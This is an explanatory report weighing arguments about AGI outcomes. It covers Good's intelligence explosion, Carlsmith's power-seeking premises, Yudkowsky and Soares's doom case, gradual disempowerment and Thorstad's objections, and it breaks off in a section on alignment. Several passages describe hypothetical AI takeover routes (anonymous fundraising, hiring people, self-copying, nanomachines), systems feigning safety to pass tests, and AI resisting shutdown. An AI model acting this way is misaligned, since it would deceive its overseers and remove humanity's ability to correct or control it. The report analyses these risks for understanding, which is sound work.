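# Would Artificial General Intelligence Be the Best or the Worst Outcome, and How Pessimistic Is It Rational to Be?

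## What is being asked: AGI, the singularity, and the range of outcomes

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence (AI) that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as skilled humans. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in practically every intellectual field. Since the 1960s, statisticians, novelists, philosophers and computer scientists have asked what would happen to people if such machines existed. Some expect an end to disease and poverty, some expect an end to humanity, many think either is possible, and others expect neither.

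### What counts as AGI

People disagree partly because they define AGI differently. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has described it as a system that can do more or less any cognitive task a human can. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) quotes him and objects that this leaves out physical tasks such as moving about, and that human thinking is not very general anyway. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Hendrycks and colleagues, defines it as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It uses tests adapted from human psychology to score AI systems in ten areas, including reasoning, memory and perception. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 27% and the later GPT-5 57%. The models of that time knew a great deal but were very weak at storing long-term memories. Both scores date from October 2025, so they are a poor guide to newer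 systems.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) compares several definitions of AGI and shows that whether a system qualifies depends on which one is used. The models of 2025 fail the well-educated-adult standard because it requires matching such an adult across the whole range of abilities, and theirs were uneven. The same models might qualify under a definition based only on economically useful output. A forecast of AGI by some year therefore means little unless the forecaster defines the term.

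In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) proposes measuring intelligence only by what a system does. He argues that a machine with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not it was conscious.

### The intelligence explosion and the singularity

The central idea comes from I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on German codes during the Second World War. Good (1965) began *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* by claiming that human survival depends on the early construction of an "ultraintelligent machine", one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better machine than people can, that machine could design a better one still, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence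 far behind. People would never need to invent anything else, provided the machine was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

Later writers often drop that condition. Chalmers's quotation of the passage ends just before it, though Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) keeps it. Good came to doubt that anyone could meet it. *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, by the documentary filmmaker James Barrat, describes a biographical note that Good wrote for an award in 1998. In it Good suspected that "survival" in his paper's opening sentence should now read "extinction", because international competition would keep people from stopping the machines taking over. The note gives no worked-out argument for the change, so it is better evidence of how one well-informed man's opinion changed than of what will happen.

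Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, popularized the term "singularity" for the point at which intelligence greater than human drives progress and people's existing models of the future stop working. He said he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. He thought it could come about through computers, large networks that "wake up", people merging closely with their machines, or biologists improving the human brain.

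Writers have since used "singularity" in several senses, which Chalmers distinguishes. In the loose sense, it is any period in which ever faster technological change has unpredictable results. In the strict sense, it is a point at which speed and intelligence become infinite. Chalmers himself uses the word for Good's intelligence explosion, which falls between the two. In this report, the word means the hypothetical period in which AI improves itself so fast that human life changes beyond prediction.

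The strict sense rests on a short piece of arithmetic. Suppose that computing speed doubles for every two years of designers' work, and that the designers are themselves machines running on the computers they improve. The first doubling takes two years. The designers then work twice as fast, so the next takes one year, the next six months, and so on:

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

Within four years there would be infinitely many doublings. Chalmers notes that this is physically impossible, but he doubts that human brains are anywhere near the physical limits.

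Chalmers's more careful argument has three premises: there will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human; soon after, there will be AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human; and soon after that, there will be AI as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He qualifies each premise with "absent defeaters", where defeaters are disasters, lack of motivation, or deliberate prevention. He allows centuries for the first step and decades for each of the others. He concludes that superintelligence will come unless something stops people or machines from using their abilities to build it. The argument leaves open whether superintelligence would be good, and Chalmers lists both a cure for all known diseases and an end to the human race as possible results.

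### A scale of outcomes

Stephen Hawking predicted in 2016 that powerful AI would be "either the best, or the worst thing, ever to happen to humanity", and said that nobody yet knew which. He was speaking at the opening of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge on 19 October, and the transcript appears in the University of Cambridge's *The best or worst thing to happen to humanity*. He had been more cautious ten months earlier, when an announcement by the University of Cambridge (2015) quoted him as calling this only "likely". In the 2016 speech he also mentioned less extreme outcomes, such as economic disruption and new ways for a few people to oppress the many.

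A fuller scale runs from the best outcome to the worst:

| Outcome | What it would mean | Could people correct it later? |
|---|---|---|
| Flourishing | An end to most disease and poverty, fast scientific progress, wide freedom to choose how to live | Yes, if humans keep control |
| Moderate gain | Better medicine and higher incomes, on the scale of earlier technologies | Yes |
| Little change | AGI never arrives, or it arrives and daily life goes on much as before | Yes |
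| Moderate harm | Unemployment, new weapons or more concentrated power, in societies that survive and adapt | Mostly |
| Disempowerment | Humans survive but permanently lose control over their future | No |
| Extinction | No humans remain | No |
| Suffering worse than extinction | Suffering on a scale far beyond any so far | Perhaps never |

An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects, so the term includes disempowerment. An "s-risk" is a risk of the outcome in the last row. People in the field use "p(doom)" for someone's stated probability that advanced AI causes an existential catastrophe, but some mean only extinction. Two people with identical expectations can therefore give different figures because one of them counts a future in which humans survive but have no say in what happens.

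Two bloggers, Rudolf and Florence, describe the best outcome fairly concretely. They start with software that handles tax returns and parcel returns, go on to expert advisers and tutors for everyone, and end with AI-driven research that cures disease in general. More than 50 million people a year die against their will, and the bloggers consider each of those deaths a moral tragedy that sufficiently advanced medicine could prevent. They also accept that AI might cause human extinction.

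Vinge wrote that physical extinction might not be the scariest possibility. He pointed to the ways humans treat animals and imagined roughly human-level minds serving as components in larger systems, some of them so single-minded that a person like that in his own day would be put in a mental hospital. He also doubted that the best case could be placed on any scale of good and bad outcomes. He argued that a mind that lives indefinitely must keep growing, and might end up with little sympathy for the person it once was. If minds can merge and copy themselves, he thought, the usual ideas of good and evil no longer fit. This is a fair warning about the far future, but it doesn't help rank the outcomes that people now argue about, most of which involve recognisable humans who are better off, worse off or dead.

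### Why the outcome might be extreme

Hawking gave no argument for leaving out the middle of the scale, but others have. They argue that intelligence is a general means to ends, so a system that outperforms humans at everything, including research, persuasion and strategy, will get far more of whatever it aims at than any person or government has. People will get a great deal of what they want if the system aims at that, but its success will leave little room for them if it aims at something else. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* describes two ways such a system could come to decide the future: quickly, through very powerful technology or an intelligence explosion, or gradually, because greater intelligence keeps winning it more power and resources than humans have. In both cases, people who noticed a mistake afterwards could no longer correct it.

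William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse report in Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that many who expect superintelligence see the outcomes as "effectively all-or-nothing" because they think nearly everything depends on alignment. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its makers or humanity intend. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this view is too narrow, and want people to prepare for the whole range of disorienting developments that an intelligence explosion would bring.

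The simplest objection is that earlier technologies had mixed effects. Industrialisation made people richer but damaged the natural world, as Hawking remarked in the same speech. The physicist Michael Nielsen (2024) argues in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* that deeper understanding of the world repeatedly gives people more power both to improve it and to harm it, in genetic engineering and geoengineering as well as in AI. This record suggests that AGI would also bring a large mixture of gains and damage, falling on different people.

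How much we can infer from past technologies depends on why their mixed results turned out tolerable. Rudolf and Florence call the industrial revolution arguably the best thing that ever happened, but they attribute part of that to luck. Industry happened to make a nation's power depend on a large, educated and prosperous middle class, and nobody knows what an economy run by AI would reward. The owner of a steam engine also still made every decision, whereas automating mental work means automating decisions, and with them the exercise of power. So the historical comparison holds as long as people can notice what goes wrong and change course. Those who regard AI as a normal technology expect people to keep that ability.

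The case for extreme outcomes also has weak points. It applies much better to superintelligence than to AGI, because many skilled workers and other machines would resist a machine that merely matches skilled workers. It is most persuasive when one system, or several with the same aim, gets far ahead. A hundred rival systems with different owners could produce a middling outcome. Superintelligence may not come soon, either. *What Good is Superintelligent AI?* (2025) finds too little reason to believe that people are close to a superintelligence able to solve major human problems. A long delay would make both very good and very bad outcomes less likely in the near term.

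### Pessimists who want AGI

People who fear the worst outcomes from AGI often also believe in the best ones. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit organisation in California, considers human extinction the default outcome if governments do not halt development. Its research leadership would put the probability at "upward of 90%" without an aggressive policy response in the near term. Yet Rob Bensinger, who works on communications at MIRI, reported on Twitter that its leaders think never building AGI "would be the worst catastrophe in history" and would forfeit nearly all of the future's value. They are pessimistic about AGI built soon and with present methods, but they hope for as much from AGI built well as any enthusiast does.

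The physicist Anthony Aguirre also criticizes the race to AGI, but he doesn't share those hopes. In Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future*, he wants to prevent uncontrollable AGI and superintelligence, at least for a while, and to get AI's benefits from systems that remain human tools. He and MIRI both want governments to stop the present course, for partly different reasons.

### Four questions, and how to put numbers on them

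Someone who says "I am not worried about AGI" may mean that it is centuries away, that it would be safe, that the feared result would not be so terrible, or that worrying changes nothing. These answer four different questions: whether AGI comes, what follows if it does, how good or bad that would be, and what to do. Engineering and investment mainly affect whether AGI comes. What follows depends on how the machines behave and what people do with them. No measurement can settle how bad a given future would be. What to do depends on the answers to the other three questions and also affects them, which is why MIRI makes its figure conditional on policy.

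A *credence* is a degree of belief expressed as a number between 0 and 1. Chalmers reported one in 2010: somewhere over one-half that human-level AI would exist before 2100. A *conditional probability* is the probability of one thing on the assumption that another happens. Suppose Anna thinks there is a 30% chance of AGI by some date, and a 20% chance of catastrophe if AGI arrives by then. Her overall probability of a catastrophe from AGI that arrives by that date is

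0.30 × 0.20 = 0.06, or 6%.

Ben agrees with her on every point. If someone asks both for their p(doom), Anna may say 20% and Ben 6%, and a listener will think Anna is much more pessimistic. It is just as easy to mistake disagreement for agreement. Carla gives AGI a 60% chance by the same date and catastrophe a 10% chance if it comes, so she also arrives at 6%, though she disagrees with Anna about both probabilities. The 6% also leaves out the risk from AGI that arrives after that date, which could raise the total considerably.

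*Updating* means changing a credence in response to evidence. In the Bayesian method, which Good used all his life, a person starts with a degree of belief and shifts it according to how much better the evidence fits one possibility than the other. Anna's 20% corresponds to odds of 1 to 4. If researchers publish a result that is twice as likely if AGI would end in catastrophe as if it would not, those odds double to 2 to 4, a probability of one-third. Her overall figure then rises from 6% to 10%, provided the chance of AGI stays the same. A credence of exactly zero can never rise this way, however strong the evidence. Barrat says that Good, an atheist, gave God's existence a small positive probability for that reason.

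*Expected value* is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. On an invented scale, flourishing might score +50 and catastrophe −100. If AGI must lead to one or the other, and the chance of catastrophe is 20%, the expected value is 0.8 × 50 − 0.2 × 100 = +20. Someone who scores catastrophe at −300 gets −20 from the same probabilities. Intermediate outcomes also matter. If half of the 80% moves from flourishing to a moderate gain worth +5, and catastrophe stays at −100, the expected value falls from +20 to +2.

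We can't use any of these totals to decide whether to build AGI until we also have a figure for the world without it. In 1965, Good thought that such a world would not survive. According to Bensinger, MIRI's leaders would score it very low. Aguirre, who expects human-controlled tools to bring the benefits anyway, would score it high.

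## The argument that superintelligence ends in catastrophe

People who expect the worst from superintelligence usually reason in steps. Companies will build AI systems that pursue goals and outdo humans at the things that bring power, and will have good reasons to use them. Safe systems will be harder to make than ones that merely look safe, so some systems will seek power that nobody meant them to have. If those systems gain power and keep it, humanity loses its future. Any step could fail, so the chance of catastrophe depends on how likely each step is once the earlier ones have happened.

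### Carlsmith's six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joseph Carlsmith, then an analyst at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, split this reasoning into six premises and gave each a probability.

His premises concern what he calls APS systems, for "advanced, planning, strategically aware". These systems outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science, military strategy, hacking or persuasion. They make plans and carry them out, and their model of the world is accurate enough to represent what they would gain from power over people. They need not be superintelligent, because they may be worse than people at many other things.

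Each premise below assumes that the ones above it are true, and all of them concern the period up to 2070.

| Premise | Probability (2021) | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that look attractive enough to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
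| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power, and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5%. That figure accounts for the 35% chance that nobody can build such systems by 2070. Dividing it by 0.65 gives about 8%, the risk by 2070 if the systems do become feasible.

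In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that raised his total to more than 10%, but he gave no new figures for the separate premises. Doubling either of the two 40% figures alone would bring the product to 10.3%.

He doubted the second premise because collections of narrow, specialised programs might do most of the work, and nobody would then need systems that plan. That doubt is weaker in 2026, when AI companies sell agents that plan and carry out long tasks on their own.

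The third premise depends on how developers make AI. In machine learning, they search for a system that scores well on some measure of behaviour, but they neither choose nor fully understand the objectives it ends up with. Greater intelligence would not necessarily correct a bad objective. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis* holds that how intelligent a system is puts almost no limit, in principle, on what it ultimately wants. Carlsmith gives the example of a chess program set to lose. Making it more intelligent makes it better at losing and does not lead it to try to win. The thesis is only about what is possible. In practice, intelligence and decent goals might still tend to occur together, and developers are trying to make sure that they do.

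An odd goal is dangerous only if it leads to a struggle for power. Money, computers and not being switched off help with almost any goal, so systems with very different goals might all try to secure them. Philosophers call this *instrumental convergence*, and it doesn't require the systems to hate people. Carlsmith contrasts such a system with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but doesn't work against the people cleaning it up.

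Several researchers have tried to prove mathematically that most goals lead to power-seeking. David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, raises five challenges to such proofs in *What power seeking theorems do not show* and applies them to two of the best-known models of power-seeking. The weak form of the claim, that most goals lead to seeking some power, is easy to accept without proof, because nearly everybody finds money useful. The argument for catastrophe needs a much stronger form, in which systems pursue power to lengths that ruin everyone else. The example of money doesn't support that form, since very few people try to own everything.

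Carlsmith gave the third premise a probability of only 40% because he expected ordinary testing to reveal many bad systems, and because developers would fear lawsuits, regulation and harm to themselves. A system could pass the tests by pretending to be safe, but he thought this was a fairly specific behaviour that requires the system to care about what happens after deployment.

The AI incidents of 2026 caused far less than the trillion dollars of damage in the fourth premise, which is about six times the damage from Hurricane Katrina. Carlsmith expected people to see smaller failures first and learn from them. He also expected the least careful developers to continue anyway and pressure the others to follow.

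The fifth premise is that the disaster would grow into a permanent loss of human control. Power-seeking systems could steal or earn money, hack into computers, run many copies of themselves and persuade or pay people to help. Carlsmith points out that this wouldn't require a single system to rule the world, since chimpanzees have no say in it now even though no single human rules it. But other AI systems and better computer security would make this harder, and frightened governments might react strongly. He found precedents for both weak and strong reactions. Governments have known about climate change for decades without solving it, yet several countries cut back nuclear power, perhaps by too much, after a few accidents.

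Carlsmith warned readers to treat all these numbers as tentative. When he used low and high estimates for every premise, the product ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his own central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. He added that most of the people he discussed the subject with were friends and colleagues already worried about it.

### Why Yudkowsky and Soares are nearly certain

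Eliezer Yudkowsky, the co-founder of MIRI, and Nate Soares, its president, think the later steps are nearly certain. They made their case to the general public in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), they believe that losing control is the default outcome of building superhuman AI.

The title leaves out a condition in their central claim. Lawfare, a website on law and security, quotes them as saying that everyone on Earth will die if anyone builds superintelligence with "anything remotely like current techniques" and anything like the present understanding of AI. They therefore give no probability that anyone will build it, and their near-certainty is about a different question from Carlsmith's 5%. The 8% figure is a fairer comparison, though it still concerns weaker systems and covers only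 the period to 2070.

One of MIRI's reasons for expecting catastrophe is that developers grow AI systems more than they design them. Engineers set up billions of numbers, and training adjusts them until the output is good. Because nobody writes the goals in, they can't be read off and checked. MIRI also thinks a superintelligence is very likely to pursue goals, partly because goal-directed behaviour is worth money.

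Another reason is that people may get only one try at aligning a superintelligence. In his review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Steven Adler stresses that Yudkowsky and Soares think people could solve alignment with enough attempts. Engineers learned to build safe aircraft by studying crashes, but nobody could study the failure of a machine that had killed everyone. This reason is strong only if people can learn little about stronger systems from failures in weaker ones.

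*Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, written some years before the book, gives Soares's reasons for thinking that such a machine would win, along with Carlsmith's replies. Soares argues that the main thing anyone lacks for taking over the world is clever thinking. He thinks a sufficiently capable system could get money anonymously over the internet, hire people for physical tasks, and design tiny machines that spread unnoticed into every human body and then kill everyone at once. He also expects AI's power to grow in jumps. Trained software engineers can achieve things in a hundred thousand hours that six-year-olds cannot achieve in a million, and AI might cross such a gap quickly. Carlsmith found this comparison persuasive, but he noted that the first aeroplanes flew only hundreds of feet and got better step by step.

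The size of the jumps affects whether people get a warning. Soares thinks few systems will be able to do a trillion dollars of damage without also being able to kill everyone. He expects governments to waste any warning that does come, as he thinks they wasted the coronavirus pandemic by not banning risky research on viruses. Carlsmith found that example fairly compelling, but answered that far smaller nuclear accidents had changed policy, and that an AI that killed 50 million people would probably lead to research bans and threats of war.

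In the same exchange, Soares put his own numbers into a shorter version of Carlsmith's argument with three steps.

| Step, by 2070 | Carlsmith (2021) | Soares |
|---|---|---|
| APS systems become feasible | 65% | 85% |
| Aligned ones are much harder to build than misaligned ones that look attractive | 35% | 95% |
| Misaligned ones disempower humanity, and this is an existential catastrophe | 20% | 95% |
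| Product | about 5% | 77% |

Soares's total is about 17 times Carlsmith's. The first step contributes a factor of only 1.3, the second 2.7, and the third nearly 5. Soares and Carlsmith therefore disagree much more about what happens after people build such machines than about whether people will build them.

Critics of the book attack different steps in its argument. Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing* reports that many people in the industry accept that superintelligence will come and will be powerful, and dispute only whether developers can give it good goals. It argues instead that the book's weakest claim is that greater intelligence would enable a machine to kill everyone, and that people could keep control much more easily than Yudkowsky and Soares suppose. Clara Collier, in *More Was Possible*, complains that some of the book's examples don't quite make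 sense and that it doesn't fully explain some of its premises.

Soares's reasons support a serious chance of catastrophe better than they support a 95% chance. He predicts that AI's power will jump and that warnings will be useless, but these predictions are about machines that don't exist yet, and his evidence for them is mostly comparisons. He also gives much better odds if AGI arrives after 2070, so he thinks the result depends on how much time people have to prepare.

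### Losing control without a takeover

Humans could also lose control without any machine rebelling. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well at present because people steer them on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and because these systems cannot function without them. The second reason is easy to overlook because it has always been true. Even brutal regimes have depended on human workers and soldiers, and tended to collapse if they could not meet basic needs.

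The economy is the clearest example. Consumers account for about 70% of spending in the United States, and for over a century about 60% of the country's income has gone to workers. Shops sell what people want because people have money to spend, and most people have it because somebody needs their work. If AI does that work more cheaply, the money that now pays workers will go elsewhere.

This result could come about even if nobody wants it. A firm that makes humans check every decision will be slower than a rival that lets AI decide, and may lose its customers. A trained AI system can be copied for the price of the computers it runs on, whereas a human expert takes years to train. Employers pay taxes on human workers and must follow safety rules for them, but they face few equivalents for AI. Young people and companies may also stop investing in skills they expect machines to take over, which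 makes the machines more necessary.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of loss. In *relative disempowerment*, people stay well off but have less and less say in what happens. Suppose the economy grows tenfold, from 1 unit to 10, while the share of spending that humans control falls from 90% to 20%. Human spending more than doubles, from 0.9 to 2 units, and most people would feel that things were going well, though humans would no longer control the other 80% of spending. In *absolute disempowerment*, people can't meet their basic needs even though the world is rich. AI-run businesses might outbid them for land and energy, and doubled incomes would help little if the price of food had risen fivefold.

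People could try to stop this through politics, but the same process would weaken their political influence. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend those profits on lobbying and shaping public opinion. A government funded by taxes on AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens than one funded by taxes on their work.

If this is right, making every AI obey its owner would not be enough, because owners could still replace people with obedient machines. Humanity could lose its power even if Carlsmith's third and fourth premises were both false. He left such cases out of his estimate, so their probability should be added to his figure.

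*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) reasonably objects that gradual scenarios assume uninterrupted technological progress while people lose their place in society. Millions of people who have lost their income might vote for a ban, riot, or stop buying what the AI economy makes, and any of these could slow the technology down. A slow process also gives people time to act while they still have votes, shares and control of the army. The argument for gradual scenarios gives strong reasons why the pressure would exist, but weaker ones why the loss would become permanent before enough people resisted. It also requires AI to take over nearly all work. If some important jobs still need humans, those humans keep some bargaining power.

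### Too many steps, or too good a story

Soares objected to Carlsmith's method as well as to his numbers. Someone who wants to be reasonable about an uncertain claim tends to give it a probability near 50%. Multiplying six such probabilities gives about 1.6%, and multiplying three gives 12.5%, whatever the subject. Even five steps at 80% each give only 33%. Carlsmith's 5% falls between 1.6% and 12.5%, and Soares suspected that it came mostly from splitting the argument into steps. Yudkowsky named this error the multiple-stage fallacy.

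There is nothing wrong with the multiplication itself. The trouble is that people find it hard to imagine the earlier steps as having really happened. Suppose there is an even chance that the world turns out careless about AI or careful about it. In a careless world each of four safeguards fails with a probability of 80%, and in a careful one with a probability of 20%. Each safeguard then has a 50% chance of failing, considered alone, and someone who multiplies four of these gets 6%. The right answer is much higher:

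0.5 × 0.8⁴ + 0.5 × 0.2⁴ ≈ 0.21, or 21%

The first failure is evidence that the world is careless, which makes the later failures more likely. The correct probabilities for the four steps are 50%, 68%, 76% and 79%, each assuming that the earlier steps failed. Soares likewise says that the later probabilities in a chain should be more extreme.

The estimate also depends on which outcome one breaks into conditions. Soares gives an example in which humanity survives only if it has at least twenty years to prepare, alignment turns out fairly easy, and researchers take it seriously and competently. If these conditions have probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, the chance of survival is 22.5%. He does not offer these numbers as his own estimates. Carlsmith replies that people might survive even if one or more of the conditions failed. If they had a 50% chance in those cases, the overall chance of survival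 would rise to about 61%.

Carlsmith anticipated part of this problem. His three-step version gives nearly the same total as the six-step one, but this is a weak check because, as he admitted, he had got used to thinking in six steps. He also noted that the product is a lower bound, since a catastrophe could happen even if one of the premises were false, and he would have added a percentage point or two for that.

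The opposite mistake makes catastrophe look too likely. Adding details to a story can only lower its probability, but it often makes the story easier to believe. Psychologists call this the *conjunction fallacy*. Suppose the chance that AI takes over by any means is 10%. A novelist describes a system that copies itself onto rented computers, earns money by fraud and pays an unsuspecting technician to make a virus. If AI does take over, suppose that each of these details has a 30% chance of being part of how it happens, given the ones before. The whole story then has a probability of

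0.10 × 0.30 × 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.0027, or about 0.3%

A reader who finishes the novel thinking that its events will probably happen overestimates their probability by a factor of more than a hundred. Readers can make the same mistake with stories about a golden age, or about a safety plan in which every part works.

Sceptics can make a related mistake by refuting one story and assuming they have refuted them all. Forty different routes to a takeover, each with a probability of 0.25%, would add up to 10%. Besides tiny machines, Soares mentions hacking, engineered diseases and the manipulation of human minds as possible routes.

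Carlsmith thinks some claims really do have many parts. Splitting a prediction into steps is the right way to see why, for example, someone is unlikely to win the lottery and then be struck by lightning during a shark attack on New Year's Day. He had a similar doubt about his own argument, because it describes a very specific future, and such visions are usually wrong. No fixed correction, up or down, will therefore fix every estimate. A better method is to take each step in turn and ask what one would believe if the earlier ones had already happened. For the fifth premise, that means imagining a world that has just suffered a trillion dollars of damage from AI and still has the technology.

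### Whether one system could be good enough at everything

Some sceptics focus on the fifth premise. To defeat all of humanity, a machine would need to excel at strategy, hacking, persuasion, scientific research and running large organisations. No human is close to the best at all of these. Chess champions can hold absurd beliefs about other subjects, and an unbeatable chess program can be unable to do anything else. Developers remove the flaws that affect what they sell, but they have no commercial reason to make an AI good at conquest, so it might be brilliant at its job and still be poor at that.

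The strength of the objection depends on how much the five abilities go together. If one person in a thousand reaches the necessary level in each field, and the abilities are independent, the chance that a given person reaches it in all five is one in a quadrillion. But abilities do go together to some extent in people, and more so in general-purpose AI. GPT-4 was better than GPT-3 at nearly everything because the same larger network and longer training improved its performance in many fields at once. As in the careless-world example, if one common cause drives all five abilities, the chance of having all of them may be little lower than the chance of having one.

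The skills also overlap with work that companies want done. Running a multinational business takes planning, negotiation, computer security and managing people. No single system needs to have all the skills, either. Carlsmith pointed out that copies of an AI might coordinate much better than human groups do, and that systems with different goals might cooperate against people.

A better argument from the sceptics is that such a machine's success would depend on its ability relative to everyone else's, and everyone else would have AI too. A rebel machine more capable than any human could still lose to a thousand equally capable systems that work for people. It might also have to hurry. If it expects a stronger rival with different goals to appear within a year, it has a reason to strike before it is ready, and a failed attempt would show people what to guard against.

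This reply works only if most of the other systems are trustworthy. If the same training methods give all of them similar faults, the thousand defenders are dangerous too. A failed rebellion would also help only if people used the time it gave them, because otherwise somebody would build a stronger machine. So the objection makes a quick takeover by a single system look unlikely, at least while many companies have similarly capable systems. It is a much weaker argument against a slow loss of control to many systems at once.

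### Whether self-improvement would explode

A single system could get far ahead if it improved itself very quickly. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues that nobody has given good enough reasons to expect such rapid improvement. He begins with how fast the growth is supposed to be. If intelligence doubled every two years, it would take twenty years to grow a thousandfold. In Bostrom's model of an intelligence explosion, it doubles in 7.5 months and grows a thousandfold in under 18 months.

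Fast growth often stops. A well-known 1960 model of the world's population fitted past data so well that its makers extended the curve into the future, and it reached infinity in 2026. The actual population is now a little over eight billion.

Thorstad gives several reasons to expect AI progress to slow down too. Good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. A billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research produced more than forty new US-approved drugs in the 1950s, but less than one by the 2000s. A single slow part can also hold up a whole process. If nine-tenths of a program's work becomes instant and the rest takes as long as before, the program runs only ten times faster. Chip factories take years to build, and the smallest parts of a chip are already only about ten atoms wide.

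The first of these reasons is weaker than it looks. Chalmers's four-year sum assumes that every doubling of speed takes the same amount of work from designers who keep getting faster. Suppose instead that each doubling takes more work than the last:

| Work for each doubling, compared with the last | First three doublings | Time to a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 2 years, 1 year, 6 months | 4 years |
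| 1.5 times as much | 2 years, 18 months, 13.5 months | 7.5 years |
| Twice as much | 2 years each | 20 years |
| 3 times as much | 2 years, 3 years, 4.5 years | 227 years |

Growth speeds up as long as each doubling takes less than twice the work of the one before. Thorstad reports that research behind Moore's law, the steady doubling of transistors on a computer chip, became 18 times less productive between 1971 and 2014. That period covers about 21 doublings, so each took only about 15% more effort than the one before. On this simple model, that increase would not prevent an explosion.

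Thorstad's case is stronger against the model's assumption that doubling the hardware doubles the speed of research. He cites evidence that exponential growth in computing power has produced only linear gains in chess, weather prediction and the study of proteins. The best chips of 2022 had 33 million times as many transistors as those of 1972, and few people would call computers 33 million times more intelligent. Some of this depends on how progress is measured. In chess, every gain of 400 rating points multiplies a player's expected odds by ten, so linear growth in ratings means exponential growth in odds. But nobody has shown that research ability grows in proportion to computing power, and an explosion on the scale of Bostrom's needs something close to that.

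Chalmers argued that more intelligent designers make proportionately better machines, and pointed to the difference between Alan Turing, who helped invent the computer, and an average person, who could not have done so. Thorstad replies that this is one example from the very beginning of the field, when there were still easy discoveries to make. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing and still unable to design a computer.

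Since Thorstad wrote, AI systems have begun to do much of the programming for new AI, which makes the first stage of Good's loop more plausible than it was in 2024. This doesn't refute Thorstad, who accepts that machines may add a great deal of research effort but doubts that each unit of effort will keep producing as much improvement. Even with faster programming, researchers still have to wait for experiments to finish and for new data centres. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* takes a middle position that fits this evidence. It considers the most extreme scenarios highly improbable but finds it credible that self-improvement could quickly bring changes that affect safety.

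Thorstad's objection weakens Soares's figures most. If progress is gradual, people will probably see dangerous but beatable systems before unbeatable ones, which would give them a chance to learn from failure that Soares expects them not to have. Carlsmith's estimate depends much less on rapid progress, because he never assumed an intelligence explosion and already gave weight to early warnings. Kulveit and colleagues expect progress to be slow.

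## The argument that it ends well, or changes less than expected

A good outcome from AGI also depends on several things going right. Developers must align the systems well enough, then notice and correct the faults that remain. Small groups must not use the systems to seize control. The systems must also deliver large gains, and people must share them. Other writers think AI will spread through society as slowly as earlier technologies did, so they expect neither a golden age nor a catastrophe.

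### Five steps to the best outcome

The probabilities in this table are only illustrations. Each one assumes that AGI exists and that the steps above it have succeeded.

| Step | Probability | Product so far | Result if the chain breaks here |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Developers align the systems well enough | 80% | 80% | Machines with the wrong aims, possibly a catastrophe |
| 2. Remaining faults show up early and people correct them | 85% | 68% | A hidden fault spreads, possibly a catastrophe |
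| 3. No small group seizes control | 85% | 57.8% | Rule by a few, perhaps for good |
| 4. The systems deliver large gains | 75% | 43.4% | Life goes on much as before |
| 5. People share the gains | 60% | 26% | A rich but very unequal world |

The chance of the best outcome is only a weak guide to the chance of the worst one, because other outcomes lie between them. The best outcome has a 26% chance. The chain breaks at one of the first three steps in about 42% of cases. If half of those failures are permanent, the chance of catastrophe is 21%, leaving 53% for outcomes in between.

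Multiplying can mislead here just as it did with Carlsmith's premises. Suppose there is an even chance that the world handles AI well or badly, and that each step succeeds with a probability of 95% in the first case and 45% in the second. Each step then has a 70% chance of success, considered alone, and multiplying five of these gives 17%. The right answer is more than twice as high:

0.5 × 0.95⁵ + 0.5 × 0.45⁵ ≈ 0.40, or 40%

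This mistake makes people too calm about the catastrophic chain and too gloomy about the hopeful one. The hopeful chain also leaves out the chance of recovering from a failure, since a group that seizes power may later lose it.

### Why some researchers think alignment is tractable

Researchers once doubted that a machine could even understand what people value. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* recalls a 2019 debate on this between the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Yann LeCun. At the time, leading systems learned by trial and error in simulated worlds, as AlphaGo Zero did by playing millions of games of Go against itself. Language models instead start by learning to predict human writing, and they pick up a good deal about human values before anyone trains them to behave well.

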